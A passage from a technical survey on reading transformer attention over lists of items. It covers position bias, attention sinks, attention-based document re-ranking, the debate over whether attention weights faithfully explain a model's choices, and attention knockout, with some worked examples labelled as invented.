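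| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

A ten-layer model that ignores content and puts a low weight on attention produces a U shape. The third item scores high here only because the trace starts at that item's position, and the residual stream preserves the content there. An item some distance before the answer position would benefit only if something else, such as ALiBi's penalty, favored recent tokens.

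Herasimchyk and colleagues compared three versions of rollout with the measured influence of each position in ten language models. They estimated influence from gradients, averaged over 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens in the main test, and repeated the comparison on other text collections, for 30 settings in total. They measured error as the average distance the rollout shares would have to move to match the influence profile, as a fraction of the text's length. The error was 0.62 without a residual correction, 0.60 with the conventional residual weight of one half, and 0.09 with the measured weights. In a text of 256 tokens, replacing the conventional weight with the measured ones reduces the error from about 150 tokens to 23.

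For the five models with ALiBi, they also set the content part of every matching score to zero, leaving only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured λ. This content-free rollout still came within 0.02 to 0.15 of the measured profile. (The other five models use rotary encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors, so removing the content would also remove the position signal.) The close match shows that one should expect a U-shaped average over a list even before the items have made any difference. Content could still matter in any one prompt, since the influence profile is an average over many texts, which cancels most effects of content.

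### Attention sinks

An attention sink on the first token can take up 20–50% of total attention, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head's attention must go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant, and the first token is always available. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes how the causal mask makes the first token a natural choice because it is a center node, the graph theory term for a node from which information can reach every other position.

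If a prompt opens with the list, the sink may be the first token of item A, and A's share will then include attention that has nothing to do with A. A start marker or an instruction before the list keeps the sink out of the items, but the sink still distorts their shares because its size varies. In the head from the spoon prompt, the sink had 0.46 of the attention and answer B had 0.21. If the sink grows to 0.64 in another prompt and everything else shrinks in proportion, B's share falls to 0.14, although its size relative to A's and C's shares hasn't changed.

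One remedy is to leave out the sink and divide each item's share by the total for all items, but this can exaggerate differences in heads that barely attend to any of the items. For example, a head might put 0.98 of its attention on the sink, 0.012 on A and 0.004 each on B and C. After the division, A has 60% of the attention to the items. The analyst can avoid most of this problem by adding up the weights over all heads before dividing, so that heads with little attention to the items have little effect on the result.

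Researchers disagree about how much the sink does. *BOS Summary* (2026) reviews work that treats it as a way for a head to do almost nothing, and a more recent claim that it encodes global information that shapes the output. In a text-only model, the causal mask stops the first token from attending to anything after it, so its vector is the same whatever items follow. A sink at the first token therefore can't encode information about the candidates, though a sink at a later token could.

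*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the size of the sink also depends on context length, model depth and how developers pack training texts together. A raw share of 0.10 for an item can therefore mean different things in a short prompt and a long one, or in two models.

### The attention basin

The most direct evidence about lists comes from *Attention Basin* (Yi, Ling and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2025. Yi and colleagues tested ten models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on prompts containing an instruction, a series of labeled documents and a question. They averaged each document's item attention share over all question tokens. Documents near the beginning and end of the list received substantially more attention than those in the middle, a U shape they call the attention basin. Their main chart shows it for six of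 the models with twenty documents, and they also found it in shorter lists.

The researchers tested whether the models were responding to the list's structure by removing the labels ("Document [1]" and so on), all punctuation and all capital letters, so that the documents ran together into a single text. The U shape disappeared. They conclude that the basin is a response to structure, and that the models treat the first and last blocks of a set as special.

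This conclusion is only partly secure. The experiment changed three things at once, so it can't show which of them mattered, and text without punctuation or capitals is unusual in other ways. Position also still had an effect in the altered prompts, where Yi and colleagues report a strong bias toward recent text. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, average accuracy was 37.4% when the most relevant document came last and 35.3% when it came first. Format therefore changes the shape of the position effect, and an analyst can't assume that an effect measured with one prompt format holds for another.

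The result also seems to conflict with the content-free rollout, which produced a U shape without any documents or delimiters. But the two U shapes may well have different causes, because Yi and colleagues measured attention from a question to blocks of text, while Herasimchyk and colleagues traced influence on the next token through all layers in continuous prose.

Yi and colleagues also tested whether the basin affects accuracy. They put two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six possible orders. Accuracy was higher in every model when the relevant documents received the most attention, by about 3.5 percentage points on average (52% against 48%). They take this as evidence that attention improves performance. But the orders also differ in the documents' positions, which could influence both attention and accuracy.

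Their figures also allow a rough comparison of position and content. With five documents in random order, a relevant document received an average attention score of 0.0222 and an irrelevant one 0.0058. Both kinds were equally likely to land in a good position, so most of this nearly fourfold difference must come from the documents themselves, although differences in length could contribute. Moving the relevant documents to the favored positions raised their score only to 0.0236. Analysts still have to remove position bias, but in this test its effect was small compared with that of relevance.

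### Controls for position, length and format

Reordering the items is the simplest way to separate the effect of an item from the effect of its position. Suppose an analyst runs the spoon prompt three times, rotating the answers so that each appears once in every position, and finds these (invented) shares.

| Order in the prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
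| B, C, A | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| C, A, B | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

A leads in the original order, but when each item is averaged over the three orders, B leads and the other two are tied. Averaging by position shows the position effect in this format, with 0.19 for the first place, 0.10 for the middle and 0.13 for the last.

Rotation needs only twenty runs for a list of twenty documents, but it leaves most neighbors together. B directly follows A in two of the three orders, so B's tokens can attend to A in both. Using all six orders balances this, and for long lists a random sample of orders does so approximately. If reordering also changes the model's verdict, the analyst should compare each share with the choice from the same run before averaging.

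Reordering the items doesn't change their length, so length needs a separate control. Dividing an item's attention by its number of tokens assumes that attention grows in proportion to length, which is unlikely if a head attends to only two or three key words. A regression instead estimates the effect of length from the data. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, used one in a study of prompts such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The right answer is always "Yes", but models often answer "No" when X is false, apparently because they check whether X is true instead of whether the speaker believes it.

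For 500 false claims, Nguyen and Salim measured how much of the last prompt token's attention went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, the share was higher when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. But the share is a sum over the claim's tokens, so longer claims could have produced both more attention and more errors. They therefore fitted, for each model,

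$$\text{share}=b_0+b_1\cdot\text{error}+b_2\cdot\text{length}$$

where *error* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *length* is the number of tokens in the claim. The coefficient $b_1$ is the difference in attention between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. It remained significant in the same nine models.

| Model | Difference without length control | Difference at equal length |
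|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.033 | 0.0288 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.022 | 0.0154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.006 | 0.0059 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.000 | 0.0003 (not significant) |

Length accounted for almost a third of the difference in Qwen 3.5 27B and for almost none in Llama 3.1 8B, so an analyst can't know in advance how much it matters. The regression assumes each extra token adds the same amount of attention, and it doesn't control for other properties of a claim, such as rare words. Nguyen and Salim also moved "Yes" to each of the three option positions. Models were still more accurate on true claims than on false ones at every position, but this test didn't measure attention.

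The study examined one claim at a time, so the claim's position in the prompt hardly varied. Applying the same regression to a list of candidates would require adding a term for each position and replacing the error indicator with one for whether the model chose the item.

Another control is to put answer B in all three places, so that the items are identical. Any difference in attention must then come from position, or from the fact that later copies can attend to earlier ones. However, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a repeated word such as "the" receives about as much attention in the intermediate layers as the first token of an ordinary sentence. A first token can attend only to itself, so a token preceded only by copies of itself gathers the same content, which is probably why the model processes it like a first token. Filler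 made of one repeated word would create new sinks inside the items, so varied but irrelevant sentences of the right length are safer.

The analyst can use such filler, or many different documents in random order, to estimate a baseline share for each position and then compare the real items with it. Re-ranking methods based on attention use a related correction called calibration. Yi and colleagues found that their position profiles settled after about 400 prompts, and after far fewer in some models.

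Dividing by the baseline can change the order of the items. Suppose a rollout over three items gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, so the first item ranks highest. Dividing by the uniform model's baseline of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 gives ratios of 0.82, 1.44 and 0.90, so the second item received more attention than its position would predict and the first received less. For a trained model, the baseline has to come from that model, with the same delimiters, number of items and approximate length. It should also come from the same layers, because Yi and colleagues found signs that position dominates the early layers and content the later ones.

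## Does the attention an item receives predict how the model ranks it?

Search systems often work in two stages. A fast method finds perhaps a hundred possibly relevant documents, and a slower one, the re-ranker, puts them in a better order. A language model can re-rank documents by listing their numbers in order. An analyst can also get a ranking without having the model generate any text, by putting the documents and the search query into one prompt and sorting the documents by the attention they receive from the query.

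Rankings based on attention often agree well with human judgments of relevance, so attention clearly carries information about the items. Showing that attention also predicts how the model itself would rank them requires separate evidence, because a model can contain information about relevance without using it to make its choice.

### How in-context re-ranking works

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024) proposed the basic method, in-context re-ranking, in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*. The prompt contains an instruction, the documents and then the query, so the causal mask lets every query token attend to every document. They reverse the first-stage ranking, placing the top document closest to the query, because this order worked better in preliminary experiments.

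The model processes the prompt once. For each document token *j*, the method adds up the attention weights from all query tokens, in all heads *h* and all layers *l*, and divides by the number of query tokens:

$$s_j(Q)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{k\in Q}a^{(l,h)}_{kj}$$

The model then processes the same documents with the content-free query "N/A". Since the documents come before the query, the model can reuse its stored results for them, and this second run adds only about 30% to the computation. A token's calibrated score is $s_j(Q)-s_j(\text{N/A})$. The method drops tokens whose calibrated score is more than two standard deviations below the document's average, and sums the rest to get the document's score.

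We can illustrate this with the spoon prompt by moving the question to the end. Suppose the three answers receive these (invented) attention shares, averaged over all heads.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the real question | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| With "N/A" | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Item A receives the most attention, but it would receive nearly as much without the question. The question increases attention to item B the most, so B ranks first.

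The subtraction removes attention that doesn't depend on the query. Chen and colleagues found that with "N/A" as the query, documents at the beginning and end of the prompt received more attention, as did titles, names and punctuation. But subtracting assumes that a good position adds a fixed amount of attention. If it multiplies the attention a relevant document attracts, part of the position bias remains.

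They also argue that the method avoids favoring long documents, because the weights from each query token sum to 1. This doesn't follow, since a fixed total can still be divided in proportion to length. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the point in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, using more than 4,000 searches in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. Without calibration, the relevant document outscored the longest irrelevant one in only 27% of cases with Mistral 7B and 31% with Llama-3.1-8B. Calibration raised this to 57% and 59%, which still leaves long documents with an advantage.

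### Comparison with rankings the model writes out

Chen and colleagues compared in-context re-ranking with RankGPT, a method that prompts a model to write the document numbers in order of relevance. Both methods re-ranked 100 documents found by BM25, a standard keyword search, but RankGPT worked through them 20 at a time. They scored the rankings from 0 to 100 using nDCG@10, which is highest when the most relevant documents are at the top of the first ten. BM25's own order averaged 40.1 over eleven test collections.

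With Mistral 7B, attention scored 46.6 and the written rankings 40.1. Only 34% of the written rankings had the correct format, so much of attention's lead may reflect Mistral's formatting errors. Llama-3.1-8B got the format right 99% of the time, and attention led by only half a point (49.1 against 48.6). Weighting every query equally, instead of every collection, widens attention's lead with Llama to 8.4 points, because large collections then count for more. One of these is FEVER, a set of factual claims to check, on which attention did far better (84.5 against 66.7). The written rankings did better on DBPedia, a collection of searches for people, places and things (41.4 against 35.3).

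The comparison also depends on how the analyst asks for the written ranking. *Where Relevance Emerges* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways with Llama-3.1-8B on eight collections. Attention had its largest advantage on the hardest writing task, ranking all 100 documents in a single prompt, where it scored 45.7 and the written rankings scored 42.8. When the model repeatedly chose the best of three documents and a sorting algorithm combined the choices, the written choices scored 47.5 and the best attention version 46.5.

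The original study also measured what each step of the method contributes, again with Llama-3.1-8B. The study's multi-hop questions require facts from several documents, and recall@5 is the share of the relevant documents that rank in the top five.

| Version | Two single-fact collections (nDCG@10) | Two multi-hop collections (recall@5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| No calibration | 50.0 | 58.2 |
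| Only the last query token | 46.3 | 47.2 |
| Neither step | 40.5 | 45.7 |

Calibration adds 7.1 points on the two single-fact collections. The paper's text gives 9.3, but that is the figure for only one of them. Using all query tokens adds even more.

The bottom row is close to an item attention share measured from the end of the prompt and averaged over all heads. BM25's original order scores 45.8 on the two single-fact collections, so sorting by raw attention from the last query token made the order worse. The success of in-context re-ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that other attention measures will rank documents well. The answer position could still be a good place to measure a choice, since the model was not about to name a document here.

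### What selecting heads gains

Adding up attention over all heads treats every head as equally informative. Suppose that 8 of a model's 1,024 heads each give a relevant document 0.05 more attention than an irrelevant one, while in every head the document's share also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. If this variation is independent across heads, its standard deviation over all heads is 0.64, which is larger than the total signal of 0.40. Over the 8 useful heads alone, the standard deviation is only 0.06 and the signal is still 0.40. In practice, many heads also share biases, such as extra attention to the ends of the prompt, and these don't cancel out when the heads are added up.

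Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore used labels to select heads. They took questions for which people had marked the relevant documents, measured how much attention each head sent from the question to those documents, and kept the best heads, called QRHeads. Fewer than 130 labeled questions were enough. They compared QRHeads with random heads and with retrieval heads, which earlier work had picked because they attend to a token in the prompt while the model copies it into its answer. The documents were in random order.

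| Heads used for the ranking | Llama-3.1-8B (nDCG@10) | Qwen-2.5-7B (nDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 22.6 |
| 16 retrieval heads | 43.4 | 27.4 |
| 16 QRHeads | 47.5 | 31.9 |

In Llama, disabling the top 32 QRHeads also made the model fail almost completely at finding one planted fact in a long irrelevant text. Disabling 32 of the older retrieval heads did much less damage. This shows that the QRHeads help cause the model to find the fact, whereas most attention rankings can't show causation. But the text contained no close alternatives to the planted fact, so the test doesn't show what the heads do when a model chooses among similar items.

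A head can also attend strongly to the relevant document because it attends strongly to every document on the same topic. Tran and colleagues address this with a contrastive score, which rewards a head for separating the relevant document $d^+$ from the irrelevant ones $d^-$:

$$S(h)=\frac{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}}{e^{s_h(d^+)/t}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s_h(d^-)/t}}$$

Here $s_h(d)$ is the attention document *d* receives from the query in head *h*, and *t* controls how much small differences count. For example, one head might give 0.10 to the relevant document and 0.12 to a near-duplicate, while another gives them 0.06 and 0.01. The method of Zhang and colleagues ranks the first head higher because 0.10 is more than 0.06. With *t* = 0.1, the contrastive score is 0.45 for the first head and 0.62 for the second, so the second ranks higher, and it is the one that puts the two documents in the right order.

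Tran and colleagues picked the top eight heads in each of four models using 1,000 labeled questions, each with one relevant document and 49 similar but irrelevant ones. Across fifteen collections, rankings from these heads averaged between 50.9 and 52.4, depending on the model, compared with 47.9 to 50.2 for rankings from all heads. The first-stage search had already scored 49.1, so adding up all heads clearly improved the order only in Llama. On Quora, a test of finding duplicate questions, every attention ranking in the main comparison scored below the first-stage order's 86.7. With Qwen3-4B, the eight contrastive heads scored 81.2 and all heads scored 71.3.

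A third method selects heads that remain stable when the documents change places. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Heads*, used 5,000 questions, each with two relevant and eight irrelevant documents, and moved the relevant ones to nine places in the list. They required a head to give both relevant documents more attention per token than any irrelevant document, in more than 60% of questions and at all nine places. From the heads that met this requirement and also gave relevant documents the most attention, they kept five per model and ranked the documents by those heads' votes.

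On new questions from the same dataset, HotpotQA, 88.2% of the documents that the five heads ranked in the top two in Llama-3-8B were relevant, compared with 66.3% when the model wrote out a ranking. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, the written ranking was slightly better (76.5% against 73.5%). The selected heads show that the U-shaped attention basin describes the average across heads and need not appear in every head. But they are only five of about a thousand heads, and the selection rule guarantees that they resist position effects on the data used to select them.

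### Where in the network relevance becomes readable

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues also ranked the documents using the attention in one layer at a time, for five models and two collections of web searches. In every model, the rankings were poor in the lowest layers, best somewhere in the middle and worse again near the top. Counting from 0, the best layer was 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B and 10 of 28 in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention from the best layer also gave better rankings than attention summed over all layers.

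They then fixed a block of four layers around each peak and tested it on nine other collections. The average score rose from 44.9 to 47.3 in Qwen3-4B, but only from 48.1 to 48.3 in Llama, and it fell slightly in Qwen3-0.6B. In that smallest model, the layer that did best in the first test scored 37.3, compared with 41.8 for all layers. The middle layers are therefore a good place to look, but the best layer for one set of searches may not be the best for another.

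Some of the study's most striking results depend on using the correct answers to choose the layer. On BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, Llama scored 17.5 with all layers and 20.9 with the best layer for each collection. The researchers picked those layers on BRIGHT itself and describe the result as an upper limit, which an analyst without relevance labels can't reach.

The other studies found roughly the same location. The contrastive heads are in the middle layers, as are the expert heads in Llama and Mistral, but the expert heads in Qwen-2.5-7B are somewhat deeper (layers 14 to 24 of 28). Wu, Qu and colleagues also found that rankings from the final layer were much worse, possibly because that layer is already computing the next token.

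When Tran and colleagues removed the second half of the layers from Mistral and Llama, the rankings from the contrastive heads hardly changed. Removing these layers makes the method faster, but they help determine the model's output. They could use the relevance signal alone, combine it with a preference for the first item, or not use it at all, and the attention ranking would be the same.

### Correcting the attention, and training it

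Even selected heads produce systematic errors. *ReAttn* (Tian, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes two. First, heads give too much attention to words that also occur in the query, so an irrelevant document that repeats those words can rank high. Second, a few tokens in a few documents receive most of the attention, which makes the remaining documents hard to tell apart.

ReAttn corrects the scores after the model has run. If a query word occurs in *n* of the *N* documents, the method multiplies the attention to it by

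$$w=\frac{\log\frac{N+1}{n+1}}{\log(N+1)}$$

In a list of 20 documents, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 0, a word in ten of them 0.21, and a word in only one 0.77. ReAttn then slightly raises the scores of documents whose attention is spread over many tokens and lowers those whose attention is concentrated. This second step can penalize a relevant document whose attention is concentrated because a single phrase answers the query. In the two Llama models tested, the corrections raised the average nDCG@10 by less than one point, for example from 50.0 to 50.9 with QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B.

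Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadRank*, went further and changed the model's weights. They had observed that ranking by attention gives documents in the middle of a list almost identical scores. From 211 labeled queries, they built pairs of documents with neighboring relevance grades, such as 3 and 2, and trained eight selected heads to give the more relevant document more attention. The training objective also keeps the scores close to the original model's and directly rewards differences among the middle documents. The researchers report that these differences grew, but the training made that likely whether or not the ranking improved.

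With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, averaged over eight datasets, re-ranking put 57.4% of the relevant documents from the middle of BM25's ranking (places 11 to 30 of 40, or 6 to 15 of 20) in the top quarter, but only 14.2% of the irrelevant ones. A random order would put 25% of each group there. If the prompt lists the documents in BM25's order, these documents are also in the middle of the prompt, so the figures can't separate the effect of a document's position from that of its keyword match.

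The percentages also give little indication of how many of the promoted documents are relevant. If 2 of 20 middle documents are relevant, these rates would promote about 1.1 relevant documents and 2.6 irrelevant ones. Training accounts for only part of the gap of 43 percentage points. In the smallest model, the gap was 36.6 points with HeadRank and 29.5 with QRHeads, which were not trained for ranking.

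### Agreement with labels and agreement with the model

These methods differ in how much they rely on human labels, and this affects what their success can show about an ordinary model.

| Method | What it reads | Labels used to select or train |
|---|---|---|
| In-context re-ranking | all heads | none |
| QRHeads | 16 heads (32 in a 70-billion-parameter model) | 70 or 128 questions |
| Contrastive heads | 8 heads | 1,000 questions |
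| Expert heads | 5 heads | 5,000 questions, each in nine orders |
| Four-layer block | all heads in 4 layers | two collections of web searches |
| HeadRank | 8 heads | 211 queries, and training changes the model |

In-context re-ranking is the cleanest evidence that ordinary attention reflects relevance, because it isn't fitted to relevance labels. Head selection supports a weaker claim, that attention tracks relevance in some heads out of about a thousand. Heads selected on one collection also work on others, so the finding is real, but the search favors heads that match the labels whether or not the model relies on them. HeadRank trains the model to have the right attention, so its results can't show how the original model handled its documents.

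The studies score the attention ranking and the written ranking against the same labels, but two rankings can both score well and still disagree. If the document with the most attention is right for 80% of queries and the model's written choice is right for 70%, the two could match on anywhere from 50% to 90% of queries.

When attention picks out relevant documents better than the model's written ranking does, the two rankings must differ, and a larger advantage puts a tighter limit on how well attention can predict the written ranking. In the HotpotQA test with Llama-3-8B, 88.2% of the top two documents by attention were relevant, compared with 66.3% of the top two in the written ranking. The additional relevant documents in attention's top two must be absent from the written top two, so the rankings differed on at least 22% of those places. With Mistral, only 36.5% of the written top two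 were relevant, and the rankings differed on at least 52% of the places.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows the same thing. It uses the false claim that Krzysztof Kieslowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*, and the relevant passage names the true director, George A. Romero. The attention-based ranking put this passage first, but the model's written ranking put it 28th and gave first place to a passage about a film that Kieslowski did direct. Chen and colleagues suggest that position bias and word overlap can outweigh the relevance signal when a model generates its answer. If so, a model's written ranking sometimes fails to reflect relevance information that is present inside the model.

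Calibration removes position bias from the attention, and ReAttn reduces the effect of repeated query words. Both make the attention-based ranking a better guide to relevance. But if the model's choice is also biased toward the first document or toward repeated words, the corrected attention will predict that choice less accurately than the uncorrected attention. An analyst who wants to predict the model's behavior may therefore need to keep these biases.

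In-context re-ranking prompts the model to answer the query or find relevant information, while RankGPT prompts it to rank the documents. The attention and the written ranking therefore come from separate runs with different instructions. A direct test would measure attention in the run where the model names its choice, and would focus on prompts where it chooses wrongly. Those cases would show whether attention predicts the model's choice or the relevance label, because the two differ.

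Wu, Qu and colleagues come closest to this test. They found that the expert heads gave the relevant documents more attention when the models answered a question correctly than when they got it wrong. But the models were answering questions, not choosing documents. A hard question could also both weaken the attention and cause the error, even if neither affected the other.

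## Does attention explain the model's choice?

A search system can use attention as a signal of relevance even if the attention does not affect the model's output. But the claim that a judge model chose answer B because it attended to B is true only if the attention helped produce the choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the output, and since 2019 they have disagreed about whether attention weights provide faithful explanations.

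### The dispute of 2019

The dispute began with much simpler models than today's. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In most of them, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and the model makes its prediction from that average.

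Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of which words matter. They ranked the words by attention and by gradients, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, both figures rose to about 0.65. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the recurrent network, which mixes information from other words into each word's vector.

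"Attention is not Explanation" also argues that if the weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction. To test this, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. They found such alternatives for many texts. A model that looked for diabetes in hospital discharge notes was an exception. When it predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

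In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the evidence about rankings but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with the rest of its parameters, but Jain and Wallace set the alternative weights by hand for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. Many different weightings will give the same result, because a film review in this dataset has 179 words on average and the output is a single number.

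Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the explanation claims. The existence of other weights that would have produced the same choice doesn't refute the claim that the model drew mostly on "waste" in this run. But "the model chose B because it attended to B" usually implies that the choice depended on that attention, and the alternative weights are evidence against this. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations and that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

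Wiegreffe and Pinter first replaced the learned weights with equal weights for all words. On news articles this hardly affected performance (an F1 score of 0.960 instead of 0.964), so they dropped that dataset, since a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains its predictions. They then trained whole new models to make the same predictions as the originals with different attention. The resulting weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. To see whether the new weights were as informative as the original ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them to weight the words in a simple network that processes each word separately. These are the F1 scores.

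| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original weights were much more useful, so they aren't arbitrary. On the anemia task, the two sets were equally useful. But the test shows only that the weights contain information about which words matter for the task. Like the re-ranking results, it doesn't show that the original model's output depended on those weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes Wiegreffe and Pinter as concluding that attention weights aren't the one true interpretation of a prediction, but that the experiments so far had not shown that they explain nothing.

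*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that a model trained to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, will tend to rely on the same patterns and so learn similar attention. This may partly explain why the test with second models had difficulty finding extreme alternatives. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention at all for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This result is encouraging for using attention to explain choices from a list, because choosing an item is more like finding an answer in a text than judging the tone of a review.

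*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) reports the early experiment closest to a list of items. Some of its classifiers attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. When Serrano and Smith set the highest weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, the predicted class changed in only about 9 to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. The weights were still informative, because removing the top sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But the class rarely depended on any single sentence.

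Serrano and Smith removed sentences or words from most to least attention until the model's predicted class changed, then repeated the test using gradients to set the order. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order changed the class with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

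### What carries over to generative models

These models had only one or two attention layers, while modern language models have dozens, each with many heads, so the exact figures don't apply to modern models. The effect of mixing still does. In both studies, attention was a better guide to the model's choice when each vector still represented its own piece of text, and in a transformer this is strictly true only in the lowest layer.

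The old approach is still reasonable when a model encodes each sentence separately before the attention layer, because a weight on a sentence then refers to that sentence alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent classifier of this kind, which predicts which laws apply to a legal case and presents the sentences with the highest attention weights as the explanation. The prediction could still stay the same without one of those sentences, as in Serrano and Smith's documents.

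The experiments with alternative weights are harder to repeat in a transformer. Changing the weights in the older models left the word vectors untouched, but changing them in one layer of a transformer also changes the vectors in every later layer. For example, layer 6 computes its own weights from the vectors it receives from layer 5, so changing the weights in layer 5 also affects the weights in layer 6.

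The effect can be easier to measure when the model chooses from a list. If it has to answer "A", "B" or "C", the analyst can compare the probabilities of the three letters. Serrano and Smith warn that a changed decision means little in free text, because almost anything can change the next word.

### A weight is not a contribution

Because value vectors differ in length, a token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the whole contribution,

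$$c_{ij}=a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j W_O\rVert$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ the value vector and $W_O$ the head's output matrix. They applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Special separator tokens received large weights, but their vectors were so short that they contributed little. For these tokens, weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to them most generally took the shortest vectors from them. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

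For a list of items, this suggests that raw weights are most misleading at separators and punctuation. If an analyst counts a separator as part of answer B, B's share of attention may rise a lot even though that token adds almost nothing to the head's output. Differences between ordinary tokens are smaller but not negligible. Across all tokens, the length of the vectors in a BERT head typically varied by about 22% around its mean.

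Summing vector lengths across an item's tokens can also overstate the item's contribution. If two tokens of answer B contribute vectors of length 0.3 in opposite directions, the lengths sum to 0.6 but the vectors cancel out. Adding the vectors first and then measuring the length of the result avoids this error.

Even a long vector may not favor any item. To see whether a head favors the letter "B" over "A", one can multiply what it takes from answer B by the difference between the two vectors that the model uses to compute these letters' logits:

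$$g(B)=\sum_{j\in B}a_{tj}\,(v_jW_O)\cdot(u_{\text{B}}-u_{\text{A}})$$

Here *t* is the answer position, and $u_{\text{B}}$ and $u_{\text{A}}$ are the vectors for the two letters. A contribution of length 0.3 at right angles to their difference doesn't change the gap between the two logits. If the difference has length 2, a contribution of length 0.08 pointing the same way raises the gap by 0.16. The formula leaves out the final normalization step and everything that later layers do with the contribution. To include those effects, the analyst has to change something inside the model and run it again.

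### Attention knockout

Attention knockout tests whether the output depends on a particular set of attention links. It works as follows for the link from the answer position to answer B in the spoon prompt.

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of the letter it chooses.
2. Run it again, but in the chosen layers set the matching scores between the answer position and all of B's tokens to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens.
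3. Record the new probability of the same letter and compare the two.

Knocking out attention to B also slightly raises the weight of every other token, because the weights must still sum to 1 and B's share goes to the others in proportion to their weights. In the invented head from the first section, B had a weight of 0.21. Without B, the weight of the sink at the first token rises from 0.46 to 0.58, and that of answer A from 0.12 to 0.15.

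Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, applied the method to models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They measured the relative change in the probability of the chosen answer:

$$\text{change}=\frac{p_{\text{knockout}}-p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\times 100$$

The percentage change in the chosen letter's probability is −25% for a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 and also for a drop from 0.08 to 0.06. This measure can also exaggerate the effect on the choice. If the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" all fall by half because the model starts to write something else, the change is −50% even though the preference among the three letters is the same. An analyst can check for this by dividing each letter's probability by the total for all letters.

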